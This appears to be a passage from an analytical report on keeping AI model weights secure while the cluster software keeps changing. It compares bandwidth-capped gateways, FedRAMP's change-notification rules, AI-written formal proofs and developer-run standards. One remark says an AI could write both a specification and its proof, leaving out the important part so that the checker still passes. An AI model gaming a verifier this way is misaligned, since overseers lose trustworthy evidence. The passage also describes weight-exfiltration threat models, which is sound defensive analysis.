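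If all four premises are true, an operator must choose between certified software that is out of date and current software that has no certificate. Without the fourth premise, the certifiers could keep up. An uncertified cluster could still be secure, but a government or customer outside the company would have no evaluator's evidence that it was.

The third premise has become harder to deny. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 of them across 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629. Many more patches are presumably coming, and an operator who stays on one version will not get them.

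There are four main replies to the argument, and each denies a different premise.

### A small part that stays fixed

The developer could certify one small component of a cluster, such as a gateway or a device that holds encryption keys, and treat everything else as untrusted. Only that component would need a certificate, and it might not have to change even though most of the cluster may have to.

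The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gateway. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute, in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at that level could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. Under the draft, model weights stay in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each inside one facility, and hardware at the boundary caps how many bits per second can leave. The hardware doesn't need to identify secret traffic, so it needn't change when the developer updates PyTorch or vLLM.

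The draft does not set the cap. A cap of about 25,000 bits per second would make a terabyte of weights take ten years to copy out, but it would have to be lower if the thief can compress them. A 500-word answer in plain text is roughly 24,000 bits, so the enclave could send about one answer a second. That might be enough for a company using a model for its own research, which is the main use the draft is meant for, but a public chatbot would need far more. A developer with ten enclaves would also have to divide the cap among them, because a thief who controlled all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in a year.

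The developer can leave the rest of the cluster untrusted only if several things are true:

- Every route out passes through the gateway. Disks, radio emissions and staff are routes too, so Thiergart and colleagues also ask for shielded racks, rooms without wireless devices, and two authorised people present at all times.
- Software behind the gateway can't change its settings.
- The weights are much larger than the output the developer needs. The draft states this assumption and calls for other controls where it fails.
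- Bulk theft is the only harm the gateway has to prevent.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A cap does not prevent sabotage. At 25,000 bits per second, three pages describing a new training method would also get out in about three seconds. According to a later RAND report, such algorithmic insights are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

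Perhaps for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues allow only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed to run inside an enclave. Researchers can try out unreviewed code in confined machines elsewhere on the network. A developer that wanted to run every vLLM release in its enclave would have to test and sign one every two weeks.

A key-holding device protects less than a gateway. It can keep stored weights unreadable and release the key only to an approved machine, but that machine must decrypt the weights to use them, and their safety then depends on the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that block the host computer from their memory, whatever software it runs. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't yet do this on their own, because their isolation depends on a protected area of the main processor. Intel updates its processor firmware about every three months,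 so on an Intel machine part of the system needing a certificate would keep changing.

Current accelerators also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a compromised host leaks data through a sequence of individually authorised operations. Chip makers would have to design most of the missing features into the hardware years in advance. RAND warned in 2024 that capable attackers can get into even specialised security hardware by drilling, freezing or probing it, though probably only large organisations develop the skill.

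RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) keeps much more of the system fixed. It proposes centres that only run trained models, with strict partitions, data diodes (devices that physically restrict data to one direction) and formally verified protocols between the parts. RAND believes developers could build such centres today with proven technology, but it counts fixed software among the constraints that limit their general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They are a real but narrow exception to the third premise, similar to the military niche in which the Orange Book's high-assurance systems ended up.

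### Approving the process instead of the version

RAMP and Britain's maintenance scheme both extended approval to changed versions of an approved system. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, now does the same with far less review of each change.

Under FedRAMP's older rules, a provider had to ask permission before making a significant change. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* lists adding new technology and removing components as examples, and notes that an agency could revoke a provider's authorization if it did not ask. Approval took three to four months, according to Security Boulevard's *What New Changes Are Coming to FedRAMP in 2026* (2025).

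The new rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), mostly replace permission with notice. The provider decides which category each change belongs to.

| Category | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Patching an operating system or library | Keep records; no notice |
| Adaptive | An operating system update that breaks compatibility | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
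| Transformative | Moving from virtual machines to containers | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to another class | Undergo a new assessment |

Under this scheme, a monthly Kubernetes patch would be routine. A new vLLM release would probably be routine if it broke nothing and adaptive if it did. Replacing one cryptographic module with another that meets the same standards is also adaptive. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change before sending the notices, so the rules remove much of the conflict between keeping a certificate and installing a patch. The notice period of 30 business days is about as long as a RAMP review, but the provider normally needs no approval when it ends.

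FedRAMP has two kinds of certification, Rev5 and the newer 20x, which it launched in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the new rules have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026 and will apply to existing ones from January 2027. Providers must file quarterly reports and give notice of some security incidents within 15 minutes. It is too early to tell whether the scheme catches bad changes.

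The weak point of FedRAMP's process is that providers classify their own changes. If a provider wrongly classes a dangerous change as routine, it sends no notice, and its customers have nothing to question. Under RAMP, the NSA's contact at least read a description of every change. FedRAMP can ask for the provider's records and can require advance approval as part of a corrective action plan, but usually only after something has gone wrong. For transformative changes, the rules recommend an outside assessor only where a decision needs human judgement.

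A beta version of FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* from early 2026 let providers ask their assessor how to improve their security, unless the advice might compromise the assessor's objectivity. NCSC officials had tried not to advise vendors at all. Advice probably makes the services safer, but the assessor may later have to judge work based on it.

FedRAMP is meant to help agencies trust cloud services, not to guard weights, and several of its examples of transformative change concern federal customers' data. A change that endangered only the developer's weights might not look transformative.

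The Department of Defense applies a similar idea to its own systems, and its approach suits a company running private builds better than a product certificate does. Ordinarily an official accredits a system and reconsiders after a set period or a major change. Under continuous authorization, which the department described in a February 2022 memorandum, the official can leave the approval in force while the software changes. The team must monitor its security controls continuously, defend the system actively, and build its software through an approved process. The official, who is not the developer, approves the team and its methods rather than each release, so a new release may have passed only automated tests.

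### Proving each release again

Evaluations were slow largely because people had to read the code. If an AI model could write a mathematical proof about each release and a small program could check the proof, certifiers might keep pace with vendors, which would make the fourth premise false.

Until recently such proofs took far too long. The best-known example, the small operating system kernel seL4, took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

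Claude's proofs started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, while the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 of these programs, each showing that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

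OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During the work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and prepared fixes for them.

The guarantee has limits that matter for protecting weights:

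- It covers only the code that the test programs reach. Another program might call the same library in a way that still crashes it.
- The tests are single-threaded, whereas a kernel or driver handles many things at once.
- Claude proved the result for RISC-V processors, so it does not carry over directly to the Intel machines in many clusters.
- The proof assumes that the chip and Linux behave as the mathematical model describes.

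The results for the 123 libraries are also weaker than the seL4 proof, which established that the kernel does what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash. A kernel that let every user read the weights could run for years without crashing. A proof that labels work would have to compare pairs of runs and show that when two runs differ only in their Top Secret data, a Secret program sees exactly the same thing in both. OpenNET does mention a result closer to seL4's, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code conforms to the published standard.

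The limit to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program running under Linux on 64-bit x86, the design used in Intel's server processors. Leip's team produced the proof using AI models and expert guidance, and believes it is the first of its kind to be published. The proof covers a single program, but the project aims to develop a method that others can reuse.

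Version lag depends mostly on how long it takes to redo a proof after the code changes. A proof about compiled code applies to exact instructions, so even recompiling the same source could invalidate it, which makes this stricter than the Orange Book's rule. But if redoing the proof for each new Linux kernel took a week, the current mainline release would have a valid proof almost 90 per cent of the time. A first proof gives little idea of whether a week is realistic, because much of it might carry over to the new code, or a small change might require redoing a great deal of it.

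In this approach, the reviewer is a proof checker. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the AI has to try again. Employers and deadlines don't influence the checker, so its review of the proof itself is almost completely independent.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model. An AI that wrote both a specification and its proof could satisfy the checker with a specification that left out the important part.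 The NCSC and its vendors argued for years over which objects needed access control, and a proof checker could not have settled that.

Code that a proof relies on but doesn't cover can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. Verifying the compiled program narrows this gap. One reason Leip gives for doing so is that it removes the need to trust the compiler, and a statically linked program also includes its supporting libraries. The chip remains outside the proof, and for an accelerator, only the manufacturer is likely to know enough to write an accurate model.

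### Standards without product certificates

A developer could also protect its weights without a certified multilevel system. The SL5 draft largely takes this approach, relying more on separate networks and guarded rooms than on an operating system that separates differently labeled data on a shared machine. Agencies similarly used locked vaults before they wanted multilevel systems.

Thiergart and colleagues directly specify a product certificate for one kind of component, the encryptors that protect traffic between sites. Each site must have at least two in series, from different suppliers, with cryptographic modules validated to at least level 3 of 4 under FIPS 140-3. The draft leaves other uses of cryptography to existing government frameworks, one of which calls for validated modules wherever a component supports them. The developer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery,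 for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. The hypervisor, kernel, driver and container software need no outside certificate, but the developer must test and sign them if they run inside an enclave.

Having two encryptors could also help when one needs an urgent fix. The operator could repair that one immediately and leave the other in its validated state. Until the repaired encryptor was revalidated, the link would technically violate the standard, but a validated encryptor would still protect the traffic.

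Because the developer does the testing, updates need not wait for a laboratory or a government reviewer, but the testing is less independent. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the problem well but whose employers would be subject to the requirements.

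Repeated testing can make up for some of this. The draft calls for tests of whether data can leave the system, and the developer decides how often to run them. But the draft's expected attacker is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, while 1,000 experts working for two years put in 2,000, or 800 times as much. If the testers fail to get the weights out, that is encouraging about weaker attackers but only modest evidence about this one. The testers also can't try every way in. RAND describes the openings for attack through suppliers as immense, including firmware, open-source packages and the cooling system.

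The standards themselves are unfinished, so a developer that promised today to follow one instead of buying certified products would be promising to follow a draft. The SL5 task force hopes to make Security Level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to get there. Two other 2026 publications, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, are still identifying the gaps.

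### The version now running

Users need to know that the version they are running is the one reviewers approved. Orange Book buyers could only check release numbers and settings. A newer technique, attestation, lets the hardware measure the software as it loads and sign the result with a key built into the chip. A remote party can then compare the measurement with that of the approved version. Thiergart and colleagues require this of accelerators, and a paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic includes it among a service provider's guarantees. Attestation identifies the software but gives no evidence of its quality. Without it, however, users can't be sure that even a flawless proof applies to the software they are running.

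Suppose NVIDIA releases a driver on Monday that stops one job from reading data that another left in the accelerator's memory. The table shows how the operator could install it under each approach.

| Approach | When the operator can install it | Who reviews the new driver | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small certified gateway | At once, if the driver is outside the trusted part | Nobody has to | Data can't leave faster than the cap, whatever the driver does |
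| Approved process | At once, without notice if the change is routine | The provider, with outside assessors perhaps sampling it later | The provider has an accepted way of making changes |
| Proof for each release | When a proof about the new driver passes | A checker for the proof, people for the specification | This exact driver has the stated property, if the chip matches the model |
| Developer standard | After the developer tests and signs it | The developer's staff and any outsiders they invite | The developer's controls passed their latest test |

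A proof would give the user the most assurance about the driver itself, but the results that Anthropic and Leip report are for libraries and a single program, which are much easier to verify. The gateway gives less assurance, since one job could still read another's memory inside the enclave, but the user's conclusion stays true through later drivers. A gateway is also a good candidate for a proof, because its code can be short and seldom has to change.
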